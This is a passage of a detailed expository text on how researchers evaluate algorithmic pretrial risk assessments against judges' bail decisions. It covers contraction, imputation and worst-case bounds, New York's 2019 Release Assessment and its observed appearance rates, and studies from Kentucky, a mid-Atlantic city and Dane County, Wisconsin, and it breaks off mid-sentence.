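One of contraction's two assumptions is that lenient and strict judges within a group of cases saw comparable defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues found no systematic relation between defendants' recorded characteristics and a judge's leniency. Nobody can check unrecorded traits the same way, but they seem unlikely to be related to leniency when the work schedule determines who hears the case.

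The other assumption is that, among defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges are about as risky as those released by stricter judges. Otherwise, the model's performance as estimated by contraction may reflect the lenient judges' skill in using hidden information.

In a hypothetical example, 100 defendants look alike on file, but 20 of them show a warning sign in the courtroom. If released, 60% of those 20 would miss court, compared with 10% of the other 80. A lenient judge who notices the sign jails those 20, and 10% of the 80 people released miss court. A stricter judge who doesn't notice it jails 30 people at random, and 20% of the 70 released miss court. If the evaluator then uses a model to pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 80, the remaining 70 will miss court far less often than the strict judge's 70, even if the model is no better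 than chance.

The researchers tested for this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and using it to predict the outcomes of people released by stricter ones. In the example, the model would predict 10%, but the recorded rate would be 20%. In the real data, the predictions matched the actual rates closely in each of the four stricter fifths, at low and high levels of risk.

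If the stricter judges' extra jailings had removed people with a meaningful warning sign, the defendants they still released would have missed court less often than the model predicted, but these defendants did not. In principle, skill among the lenient judges could offset skill among the strict ones and produce the same match, but this would have to happen in all four groups and across the whole range of risk.

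The researchers also compared each judge's decisions across groups of cases, since the same judge often releases a larger share of defendants in one group than in another. If that happens because the defendants look safer in ways the file omits, they should miss court less often than the model predicts. The researchers regressed the outcome on predicted risk and on the difference between the judge's release rate in that group and the same judge's overall rate. The coefficient on the difference was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.012. When a judge's release rate was 10 percentage points above normal, missed court dates were therefore about 0.1 points higher than predicted, give or take 0.2. This estimate is precise and close to zero, but it is hard to interpret. A judge who is merely in a lenient mood would release some people who look worse in person, which would push the coefficient up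 and could hide the effect of releasing safer-looking defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether judges benefit from information missing from the file. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the file, then evaluated a rule that releases defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This rule follows the judges' general habits but ignores anything outside the file that influenced a particular decision. If those influences were useful private knowledge, the rule should do worse than the judges, but it did much better. The researchers concluded that unrecorded influences, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, were mostly noise. This conclusion applies to judges overall, so some hidden facts could still matter a great deal in a minority of cases.

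### Re-ranking all defendants

Contraction tests the judges' ranking of defendants, but as a city's policy it could only increase the number of people jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a policy to a driver-assist system, which warns the judge before the release of a high-risk defendant. Their more ambitious proposal, re-ranking, corresponds to an autopilot. It orders all defendants by predicted risk, releases those below a threshold, and jails the rest. The city can set the threshold to produce any jailing rate. But the judges jailed some of the defendants who fall below the threshold, so their outcomes are missing.

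The researchers fill the gap by imputation. They split the working data into three parts:

- With 40% of the cases, they fit the model that ranks defendants.
- With another 40%, they fit a separate model that predicts the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files.
- In the last 20%, they apply the ranking and add up the results. If the judge had released a person whom the rule releases, they use the real outcome, and otherwise the imputed one.

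The separation matters because a single model's chance errors would make its policy look better than it is. If the model happened to underestimate the failure risk of some group of defendants, it would recommend releasing them, and the evaluation would then use the same underestimate as their failure rate.

For every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264 and released 736, and 113 of those released missed court. Re-ranking defendants while jailing the same number would reduce missed court dates by 24.7%, to about 85. Alternatively, the city could jail 41.9% fewer people, about 153, with the same 113 missed dates.

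The rule beat each of the 25 judges with the most cases, who together handled 47.2% of the test data, so its gains do not depend on a few poor judges. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, also improved on the judges, though the gain from boosted trees was 25% larger. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, re-ranking would have reduced the combined rate of missed court dates or new arrests by 18.8% at the same release rate. Alternatively, it would have jailed 24.5% fewer people with no change in the combined rate.

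All of these figures depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. The assumption fails if judges act on something that isn't in the file, such as the warning sign in the earlier bail example or the gang tattoos that Kleinberg and colleagues imagine. Splitting the data does not help, because the two models would make the same mistake.

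### Why most of the gain comes from jailing

At a fixed jailing rate, re-ranking amounts to a series of swaps. Each swap jails one person whom a judge released and releases one whom a judge jailed. Write r for the failure rate of people like the one who goes to jail, and r̂ for the imputed failure rate of people like the one who goes free. The expected number of missed court dates then falls by

$$\underbrace{r}_{\text{observed}} - \underbrace{\hat r}_{\text{imputed}}$$

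Only the term with the hat involves a guess. To find out how much the result depends on that guess, the researchers split each swap into two steps, using an imaginary defendant of average risk. In the jailing step, the rule jails a high-risk person and releases the average one. In the release step, it releases a low-risk person and jails the average one. Most of the gain came from the jailing steps. Partway through the sequence, the rule begins to release people of above-average risk, because the harm from releasing them is still smaller than the benefit of jailing the high-risk people who remain free.

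The study's figures for the warning system allow a rough calculation. If judges also jailed every defendant they had released whose predicted risk was above 0.307, they would jail 67 more of every 1,000 defendants, and missed court dates would fall by 23.4%, or about 26 out of 113. This estimate uses only recorded outcomes. To return to the original jailing rate, the city would have to release 67 of the people the judges originally jailed.

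If the imputed failure rate for those 67 people is 5%, releasing them adds back about 3 missed court dates, and the net reduction is about 20%. If the judges had good reasons for jailing them that the data don't show, and the true rate is 20%, releasing them adds back about 13, and the net reduction is still about 12%. The net reduction would fall to zero only if about 39% of these apparently low-risk people missed court, so the imputed rate could be much too low without reversing the result.

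The predicted reduction in jailing has a smaller margin for error. To lower the number of jailed defendants from 264 to 153 per 1,000, the rule must release at least 111 defendants whom judges jailed, and the outcome of every such release is imputed.

### The worst case

Comparable caseloads also limit how wrong the imputation can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most lenient judges release 90 out of 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, while judges as a whole release 75. The imputation has to supply outcomes for the 25 in jail. Lenient judges would have released about 15 of those 25, and defendants released by lenient judges fail at the predicted rate in the data. That leaves 10 defendants whose outcomes must be imputed without such evidence.

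Kleinberg and colleagues therefore keep the predicted rate ŷ for the share that lenient judges would have released, and multiply it by a factor α for the rest, up to a maximum of 100%. If lenient judges release a share R_L of defendants at this level of risk, and all judges together release a smaller share R, the average failure rate they assign to the jailed is

$$\frac{(R_L - R)\,\hat y + (1 - R_L)\,\min(1, \alpha \hat y)}{1 - R}$$

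Setting α = 1 gives the original imputation, which is 20% in the example. As α grows without limit, the imputation approaches the case where everyone the lenient judges jailed would have missed court, which in the example gives (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 1)/0.25 = 52%.

Counting confirms the 52% ceiling. Of 100 such defendants, lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 miss court. The other 10 can add at most 10 more, for a total of 28. Judges as a whole release 75, who account for 15 of those 28 if they also fail at the predicted rate. That leaves at most 13 of the 25 in jail, or 52%. The argument requires comparable caseloads, but it holds however perceptive the judges are and whether or not they agree about individual defendants.

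Under this extreme assumption, 58.3% of the reduction in missed court dates remains, as does 44.2% of the reduction in jailing. That is about 14% fewer missed dates at the same jailing rate, or about 19% fewer people in jail with the same number of missed dates. The true reductions are very likely larger, because the assumption treats everyone a lenient judge jailed as certain to miss court, including people with clean records. Even the riskiest 1% of defendants missed court only 56.3% of the time after release. General methods exist for calculating such ranges, but few records include a natural experiment that makes the range this narrow.

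Hidden information could plausibly halve the estimated gains but could not easily eliminate them, which makes the study unusually strong for one based on human decisions. However, the result applies only to missed court dates.

### What the judges may have been trying to do

A rule can reduce missed court dates and still make worse decisions if judges or the public also care about other things. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted payoff bias*. It can occur even when every prediction is correct, because the score leaves out something that matters. Hidden information is a different problem, which leads an evaluator to mispredict the outcome.

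New York judges were supposed to ignore public safety, but they may have been reluctant to release someone they thought violent, however reliably that person would attend court. The file records new arrests, so the researchers could check how the rule affected public safety. Ranking defendants by their predicted risk of missing court, and releasing the same share as the judges did, also reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, arrests for violent crimes by 15% and arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. When the researchers trained the model on those last three crimes instead, the rate of arrests for them fell by 57.3%, from 1.4% to 0.6%, and court attendance was still better than under the judges' decisions. These risks tend to go together, so a rule that targets one does reasonably well on the others. The estimated reductions in crime may be somewhat too high, since someone else may commit the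 crime that a jailed defendant would have committed.

Judges may also care about racial equity. Racial or ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of the people jailed under the judges' decisions and 90.1% under the basic re-ranking rule, with slightly more Black and slightly fewer Hispanic defendants under the rule. Kleinberg and colleagues report that suitably designed versions of the rule can reduce missed court dates, jailing and racial disparities at the same time.

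It is harder to check whether judges had aims that nothing in the file reflects. Jail can make defendants lose their jobs, strain their families and make a guilty verdict more likely, and these harms vary from person to person. Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 50% risk of missing court and jails someone with a 30% risk and no dependents. In the study, this counts as a ranking error, even though the judge may have predicted both risks perfectly and decided that jailing the parent would do too much harm. Contraction allows for different risk thresholds between judges, but it cannot show whether one judge deliberately sets different thresholds for different defendants.

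The law provides a partial answer, since it told New York judges to consider only one question, and a judge who weighed anything else was departing from it. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail for this reason. They warn against making the same argument about sentencing, where judges must also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. A better forecast of reoffending would therefore not show that the sentences were mistaken.

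A later paper by the economist Ashesh Rambachan makes a more cautious claim about the judges. It estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a lower limit, it does not contradict the finding that the re-ranking rule beat all 25 of the busiest judges. However, the two findings measure different things, since doing worse than a rule on missed court dates is not the same as mispredicting them.

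Money bail also complicates the comparison, because a judge who sets bail has to predict what the defendant can afford as well as the risk of flight. Some people stay in jail because the judge overestimated their means, and the researchers treat them as if the judge had meant to detain them. The researchers report that this choice makes little difference to the results.

Finally, the simulations assume that judges follow every warning and recommendation. The gains would be smaller or larger depending on how well judges chose when to overrule the model. Kleinberg and colleagues present their figures as the tool's potential, not as a forecast, and think that only a trial in real courts could show its effect. Their data end in 2013, six years before New York introduced a new release assessment. Evidence from felony sentencing suggests that the difference between a tool's potential and its actual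 effect can be large. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores changed judges' sentences, but found no robust evidence that reoffending declined. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants, who had a high risk of reoffending.

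## New York's release assessment after its introduction in 2019

The gains in the 2017 bail study were only simulated. Two years later, New York gave its judges a simpler statistical tool, the updated Release Assessment, and its designers' projections can be compared with actual outcomes. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), the nonprofit that already supplied judges with a six-item checklist, introduced the tool in Manhattan on November 12, 2019, and in the other boroughs over the next three weeks. Two outside teams had built it: Luminosity, a research firm, and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, led by Jens Ludwig, one of the researchers behind the simulation.

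### Eight factors and a score

*Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, describes the method. The teams began with 1,000,169 arrests from 2009 to 2015 in which the case continued past the first hearing. They fitted the score on 363,732 arrests from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on arrests from 2014. As in the simulation, they used a separate set of cases, 363,882 arrests from the earlier years, to impute outcomes for people who had stayed in jail. They left out 2015 because the records tracked those cases for a shorter time, so people who missed court after the records ended could be wrongly counted as having attended every hearing.

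The simulation had used boosted trees. Here the teams chose logistic regression with rounded weights, so that lawyers could check a score by hand and correct it during the hearing. Everyone starts with 25 points and can lose points on eight factors:

| Factor | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Last warrant for missing court | 6 if within a year, 4 if one to two years ago, 3 if two to five |
| Two or more such warrants in five years | 2 |
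| Any conviction in the last year | 2 |
| Misdemeanor convictions in three years | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Any felony conviction in ten years | 1 |
| Another case pending | 3 |
| Time at last two addresses | 2 if under three years, 5 if no address |
| No phone | 3 |

A defendant with a warrant from eight months ago, a pending case and no phone loses 12 points and scores 13.

The new score predicts only slightly better than the old checklist. In the 2014 data, when one of two released defendants missed court, the new score rated that defendant as the higher risk 67.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the checklist.

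The form also shows the judge an estimated appearance rate, the share of people with similar scores who would attend every required hearing. The teams averaged the recorded outcomes of released people with the imputed outcomes of everyone else to get rates of 93.0% for a score of 25 and 41.7% for scores of 0 to 3. Imputation hardly changes the estimates at the top of the scale but changes them considerably near the bottom, where judges had released fewer people. Among released defendants who scored 3, 52.7% attended every hearing, but the estimate for all defendants with that score was 44.3%.

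### Matching the number of missed appearances

A score becomes a recommendation once somebody picks a threshold. The teams wanted to recommend release on recognizance, meaning release on a promise to return with no bail or supervision, for as many people as possible without adding missed appearances. They called their method "FTA matching," after the abbreviation for failure to appear. If $s_i$ is a person's score and $m_i$ is 1 for a missed appearance and 0 otherwise, with an imputed probability for people who stayed in jail, the projected number of missed appearances at threshold t is

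$$F(t) = \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge t} m_i$$

The teams lowered t until F(t) roughly equaled the number of defendants who had missed court under the judges' decisions. In the test data of 70,597 cases from 2014, that number was 7,510.

A single threshold for all charges would have kept total missed appearances steady, but with 6% fewer in misdemeanor cases and 41% more in violent felony cases. The teams therefore set a separate threshold for each type of charge, matching projected missed appearances to the actual number. Misdemeanor defendants had missed court in 5,648 cases. The projection was 7,001 with a threshold of 5, 5,836 with a threshold of 12, and 1,437 with a threshold of 24. The teams chose 12, which was close enough. The same procedure led to thresholds of 16 for nonviolent felonies and 19 for violent ones. Felony defendants who score at least 12 but below their threshold get a middle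 recommendation, "consider all options."

With these thresholds, the tool would recommend unconditional release for 89.0% of defendants, compared with about 35% under the old checklist, and the projected number of missed appearances would stay about the same.

The sum counts only people whom the tool recommends for release, as if the other 11% all stayed in jail. But CJA's guidance for people below the threshold is to consider supervised release, and people under supervision can miss court too. The misdemeanor figures suggest how large this omission could be. Defendants who scored between 5 and 11 account for 1,165 missed appearances (7,001 minus 5,836), about a fifth of the number the teams were trying to match.

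### Three sources of error

Write π for the rule in the projection, which releases everyone above the threshold and holds the rest, and ρ for what judges did once they had the tool. Let V be the rate of missed appearances, under the old conditions or the new ones, with a hat for the estimate. The gap between result and projection then splits into three parts:

$$V_{\text{new}}(\rho) - \hat V_{\text{old}}(\pi) = \underbrace{V_{\text{old}}(\pi) - \hat V_{\text{old}}(\pi)}_{\text{wrong estimate}} + \underbrace{V_{\text{new}}(\pi) - V_{\text{old}}(\pi)}_{\text{changed conditions}} + \underbrace{V_{\text{new}}(\rho) - V_{\text{new}}(\pi)}_{\text{rule not followed}}$$

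The middle terms cancel, so the identity always holds. But nobody observes V(π) unless judges follow the rule, so the total gap does not show how large each part is, and large errors can offset each other. In New York, all three parts contributed to the gap within a few months.

### A new law and a pandemic

On January 1, 2020, seven weeks after the tool's debut, a state law ended money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. The courts cut back most of their operations in March because of COVID-19. The Vera Institute of Justice's *New York State jail population brief 2019 to 2022* (2024) calls it very challenging to separate the reform's effects from the pandemic's.

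The law changed nearly everything the projection had held fixed. It required police to issue tickets with a court date for many charges. People with tickets go home without an assessment, so the mix of cases the tool assessed changed. The law also removed jail as an alternative for most people below the misdemeanor threshold, the group whose missed appearances FTA matching had left out.

The reform also required courts to remind people of their hearings. According to the Vera Institute of Justice (2023), which campaigns against cash bail, the city's rate of missed court dates fell from 15% in 2019 to 9% in 2021. Some of that fall may be due to record-keeping. The tool's designers counted a missed appearance only if the court issued a warrant that took effect at once. Gewirtz, Patel and Cumberbatch (2024) explain in *From the Archives* that, since the reform, judges put the warrant on hold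 in nearly every case where someone misses the first date. Someone who misses that date but comes to the next hearing may therefore count as a success now, when they would have counted as a failure in 2014.

### Predicted and observed appearance rates

*CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) reports results for cases between the tool's introduction and the March 2020 shutdown. CJA's full revalidation, *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025), covers arraignments from 2022 and 2023. On March 2, 2026, CJA replaced the rates printed on the form (*Updating the Data*, 2026). The new rates are in its *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026).

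| Score | Projected from 2014 cases | Observed, Nov. 2019 to Mar. 2020 | Refreshed rate, Mar. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93.0% | 97.7% | 96% |
| 23–24 | 89.1% | 95.2% | 93% |
| 21–22 | 86.8% | 93.9% | 89% |
| 19–20 | 82.3% | 90.1% | 83% |
| 16–18 | 76.3% | 83.5% | 72% |
| 12–15 | 71.0% | 75.7% | 62% |
| 9–11 | 63.0% | 61.6% | 48% |
| 7–8 | 56.8% | 52.9% | 42% |
| 4–6 | 49.9% | 44.6% | 33% |
| 0–3 | 41.7% | 36.1% | 30% |

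The score ranked the groups correctly, since attendance falls as the score falls in every column. But high scorers attended somewhat more often than projected, and low scorers attended much less often, by 12 to 17 percentage points in the bottom four groups.

These errors nearly cancel overall. If everyone in the 2014 data had been released, about 15% would have missed court under both the projected and the refreshed rates. Among people who scored 12 or more, the refreshed rates imply 7% fewer missed appearances than the projection did. Among those who scored below 12, the refreshed rates imply that 57% would miss court, rather than the projected 42%. A reviewer who checked only the overall rate would have found the projection almost perfect, even though it gave judges far too optimistic an estimate for low-scoring defendants.

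About 60% of the cases in the early results were unfinished when the courts shut down, so the observed attendance rates are too high, as Peterson points out. Even so, among released people whom the tool had not recommended for release, only 53.6% had attended all their hearings by then, compared with the roughly 57% that the projected rates imply for the same mix of scores. The shortfall among low scorers therefore began before the pandemic. Reminders and suspended warrants cannot explain it, because both raise recorded attendance.

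Judges' access to information missing from the files is a plausible cause. In 2014 they jailed many people with low scores. If they chose those who were riskier than their files showed, the imputed rates were too optimistic, and the error became apparent when the new law required such people to be released. But police also removed milder cases from the pool by issuing tickets, which could have left a riskier group at every score. Published rates by score can't separate the two explanations.

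The revalidation also found that the score now ranks pairs of defendants correctly 79.6% of the time, up from 67.7%, although the points are the same as in 2019. Part of the improvement probably comes from the wider range of people now released, because defendants are easier to rank correctly when the group includes more of the very risky ones.

CJA kept the old thresholds when it replaced the estimated appearance rates. Misdemeanor defendants who score 12 to 15 still get a recommendation for release, but the rate shown with it is now 62% instead of 71%.

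### Who is in the 90%

The best-known result of the revalidation is that 90% of released defendants whom the tool had recommended for unconditional release attended every court date. The 2014 records imply about 88% for the same group. This similarity does not by itself show that the projection was sound, because the 90% figure excludes defendants whom judges kept in jail.

In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) studied 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. When the tool recommended unconditional release in violent felony cases, judges granted it in 30% of cases, ordered supervised release in 29%, and set bail or refused release in the other 41%. Some people in the last group paid bail and were released, so outcomes after release are missing for at most 41% of these cases.

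Among released people in this category, 92% attended every hearing. The rate for everyone with the recommendation would be 95% if all of the 41% whose outcomes are missing would have attended, and 54% if none would have. Neither extreme is believable, but 92% is a valid estimate for the whole group only if the judges' choices were unrelated to risk.

The records show that judges' decisions varied with the score even among violent felony defendants with the same recommendation. Judges granted unconditional release to 39% of those who scored 25, 29% of those who scored 23 or 24, and 17% of those who scored 19 to 22. An evaluator can correct for this by calculating attendance at each score and reweighting, but that does not correct for anything the judge learned in the courtroom that is missing from the file.

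Two other studies suggest that this remaining bias is modest. Davis Vanguard, a news site, reports on research that projected missed appearances for people charged with violent felonies in 2022 who faced bail or detention. The projected rate was 16%, compared with 13% for those released. The projection is based on charges and criminal history, so it would not account for the same hidden facts.

Gewirtz and colleagues' courtroom observations are more informative on this point. CJA staff observed 16,602 arraignments between October 2022 and March 2023 and recorded what the prosecutor asked for. In Brooklyn and Manhattan, 6% of defendants missed their first court date when the judge followed the tool's recommendation over the prosecutor's objection, compared with about 5% when the prosecutor agreed with the tool. If prosecutors' objections had reflected strong private evidence of flight risk,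 the gap should have been wider. However, the 6% figure covers only defendants whom judges released despite an objection, and the most convincing objections presumably led to bail.

The 90% also combines outcomes from different actions, since it covers everyone who was free before trial, including people on bail or under supervision. The form's estimate is for release with no conditions. If supervision helps people get to court, the attendance rate of those supervised is higher than it would have been without it.

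These problems are much smaller for misdemeanors, because the law now leaves judges few ways to jail anyone charged with one. Researchers can therefore observe many outcomes of the kind that the designers had to impute in 2014.

### A recommendation that judges often declined

Judges did not apply the rule, so even a perfect estimate for it would not have predicted the result. Goh and colleagues found that the tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of cases, almost exactly as projected. The table compares their figures with those from 2014.

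| | Misdemeanor | Nonviolent felony | Violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released unconditionally at arraignment, 2014 | 77% | 46% | 34% |
| Recommended for it by the new tool, 2021–2023 | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| Released unconditionally at arraignment, 2021–2023 | 78% | 42% | 25% |
| Share of those recommendations followed, 2021–2023 | 83% | 51% | 30% |

The tool recommended unconditional release far more often than its predecessor, but judges granted it no more often than before, and less often in violent felony cases. The tool may still have had an effect. Judges could now order supervised release instead, the cases that reached them were probably more serious on average once police were issuing more tickets, and without the tool they might have released even fewer defendants. The projected outcome of releasing 89% of defendants without conditions remains untested, since judges did so in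 only 63% of cases.

Adherence also declined. In the first months, according to Peterson, judges followed the recommendation in 44% of violent felony cases and 67% of nonviolent ones. Adherence varied by borough and charge. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed the recommendation 72% of the time in the Bronx and around 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. For violent felonies involving firearms, the citywide figure was 11%.

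Goh and colleagues cannot tell whether judges looked at the form at all, so "followed" may be the wrong word. A judge who ignores the form will still agree with it in most misdemeanor cases. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) say one general reason algorithms disappoint in criminal justice is that a human makes the final decision, and the people who build the algorithm often fail to study how that human will respond.

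### The effect of advice without new information

A change in Kentucky shows that judges' response to a risk prediction depends on more than the prediction's quality. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013. Throughout that period, judges received a statistical prediction of each defendant's risk, made by the same method. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail, but only when the predicted risk was low or moderate.

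If judges use an algorithm only for information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions, because they already had the prediction. Albright compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases over the same dates, which removes any trend common to both. Decisions not to require money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%.

Albright also compared only cases close to the line between moderate and high risk, where defendants are nearly alike. Other things besides the recommendation differed across that line, so Albright measured the jump in judges' decisions there before June 2011 and subtracted it from the jump afterwards. The relative effect was again about 50%.

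Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, part of the blame goes to the legislature that wrote the recommendation. The data are consistent with this explanation, but they measure decisions, not motives. Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges with more Black defendants in their caseloads responded less to it.

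New York's update was more like the Kentucky change than an improvement in forecasting. The new assessment ranked defendants only slightly better than the old checklist did, but the share recommended for unconditional release rose from 35% to 88%. Records from before the update could show how defendants with a given score had behaved, but not how judges would respond to recommendations they had not yet received.

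CJA's observers watched about 2,000 arraignments in Brooklyn and Manhattan in 2002 and 2003. Gewirtz and colleagues recount that the prosecutor's request was the strongest predictor of the judge's decision. CJA's recommendation had a small effect on whether the judge released someone without bail and no effect on the amount of bail.

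## Risk scores that judges can override

New York's judges often declined their tool's recommendations, but the number of disagreements does not show whether the judges' decisions were better. Two studies of other courts tried to make that comparison, and their main results differed. Most judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they were overruling, while in Dane County, Wisconsin, the score alone would have done worse than the judge.

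### Each judge at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked from a written report with the defendant's record, two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They usually made up their minds before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The law let them consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

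The algorithm recommended jail for the about 16% of defendants who had the highest score for new arrests. Judges released 54% of this group and jailed 12% of the people the algorithm would have released. Some defendants were in jail because they could not pay the bail the judge had set.

Some overrides come from strictness and others from a different view of who is risky. To isolate the disagreements about risk, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, as contraction does. Let $R_j$ be the share of defendants whom judge j releases, and $M_j$ the rate of misconduct among them. Let $M_{\text{alg}}(R)$ be the rate that would result if the court released the share R of defendants with the lowest scores. The cost of the judge's discretion is then

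$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$$

A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants the same way gets a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge's ranking is worse than the algorithm's.

The records contain $M_j$ but not $M_{\text{alg}}$, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed. As in New York, the work schedule gives judges on the same kind of shift comparable caseloads, so if one of them released everybody, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for the whole population. No judge released everybody, but release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. The researchers plotted the 62 judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where the predicted misconduct rate was 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0 point.

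They then repeated the exercise with only the defendants below a given risk score. The algorithm recommended release for just over 80% of all defendants. Among these, the line reached 13.8% at full release, which is the estimated misconduct rate if the court had followed every recommendation. Other cutoffs gave the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% to 100%.

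The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates, with a standard error of 0.5 points. After correcting for chance variation in small caseloads, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery with the same release rate, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points.

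### How much depends on the extended line

The method does not require judges to be equally skilled. Skill makes no difference to a judge who releases everyone, so the misconduct rates among defendants released by good and bad judges must converge as the release rate approaches 100%. But the method does assume that the average relation between leniency and misconduct continues beyond the most lenient judge in the data. If even the most lenient judges jail a few people who are far more dangerous than the rest, the true misconduct rate rises sharply as the release rate nears 100%, and a straight-line extrapolation underestimates it.

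The researchers checked this by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then bounding what the remaining defendants would have done. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This result depends on comparing judges with one another. If an evaluator ignores who heard which case and makes only best- and worst-case assumptions about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse could be anything from 0% to 98%.

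The published averages also allow a rough check by imputation. Among released defendants, 15.9% committed misconduct. The rate was 14.8 points higher for those the algorithm had recommended jailing than for those it had recommended releasing, or about 29% versus 14%. If jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recommendation, about 21% of them would have committed misconduct. The extended line implies only about 9%, which would mean that judges tended to jail the safer people among those with similar files. That is odd, although it could happen if poor defendants were jailed because they couldn't pay bail. The 9% is also very uncertain, because an error of one point in the population rate changes it by about six points.

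On average, the algorithm does better than the judges either way. Under imputation, about 14% of the people released on its recommendations would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% under the judges' decisions, at nearly the same release rate. This advantage would disappear only if the people whom judges jailed against the algorithm's advice would have committed misconduct about 27% of the time, almost twice the rate of released people with the same recommendation. Judges with excellent private information could have identified such a risky group, but then people released by more lenient judges should have had clearly higher misconduct rates, and they did not.

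### The judges who did better

The better results of the 10% do not appear to be just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify reliably who belongs in the better group. Experience, party and legal training did not predict who was in the group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

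Both groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and used the information in its formula similarly. To see whether the judges' other information improved their decisions, the researchers repeated the New York test that compares judges with a model of their own decisions. The better judges outperformed their model, and the others did worse than theirs. Part of this difference arises because the judges were grouped by their results.

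The judges' reactions to an alarming case are further independent evidence. After the weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another violent first-degree felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

All these judges had seen the score, so the study compares their decisions with those based on the score alone. It does not measure whether seeing the score improved the judges' decisions.

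### A lottery over who sees the score

Dane County measured that when its court was considering the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to give a yes-or-no warning of violent crime. A local formula then recommends a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return, for defendants who score 4 or less on both scales and have no warning. It recommends cash bail for the others.

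To randomize the trial, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge the PSA only for even-numbered cases (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each for two years.

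*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. It counts two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested for a new crime. A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if released on a signature bond.

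No one observes false positives, because a defendant who got cash bail never shows what would have happened on a signature bond. But the trial can still measure how the number of false positives *changes* when the judge sees the score. Every defendant who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond either gets one, which is a *true negative*, or gets cash bail, which is a false positive. The lottery makes the total share of such defendants the same in both groups, apart from chance. Let TN and FP be the two shares of all cases, with subscript 1 for cases where the judge saw the score and 0 for the rest:

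$$TN_1 + FP_1 = TN_0 + FP_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad FP_1 - FP_0 = TN_0 - TN_1$$

The right-hand side includes only people who got a signature bond, whose outcomes are recorded. The judge's reasons don't need to be in the records, but the argument assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if learning the score changed how defendants behaved.

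The counts that Imai and colleagues published show how this works:

| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

False negatives fell by 1.1 points. True negatives rose by 0.7 points, so false positives fell by the same amount. The judge's overall error rate fell by 1.7 points, but the 95% margin on this simple comparison is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant improvement. They call their estimates relatively precise, but a benefit of a few points could easily go undetected with this many cases.

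### What the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the score decided, so part of the comparison between the score and the judge depends on outcomes nobody saw. The difference in false positives is

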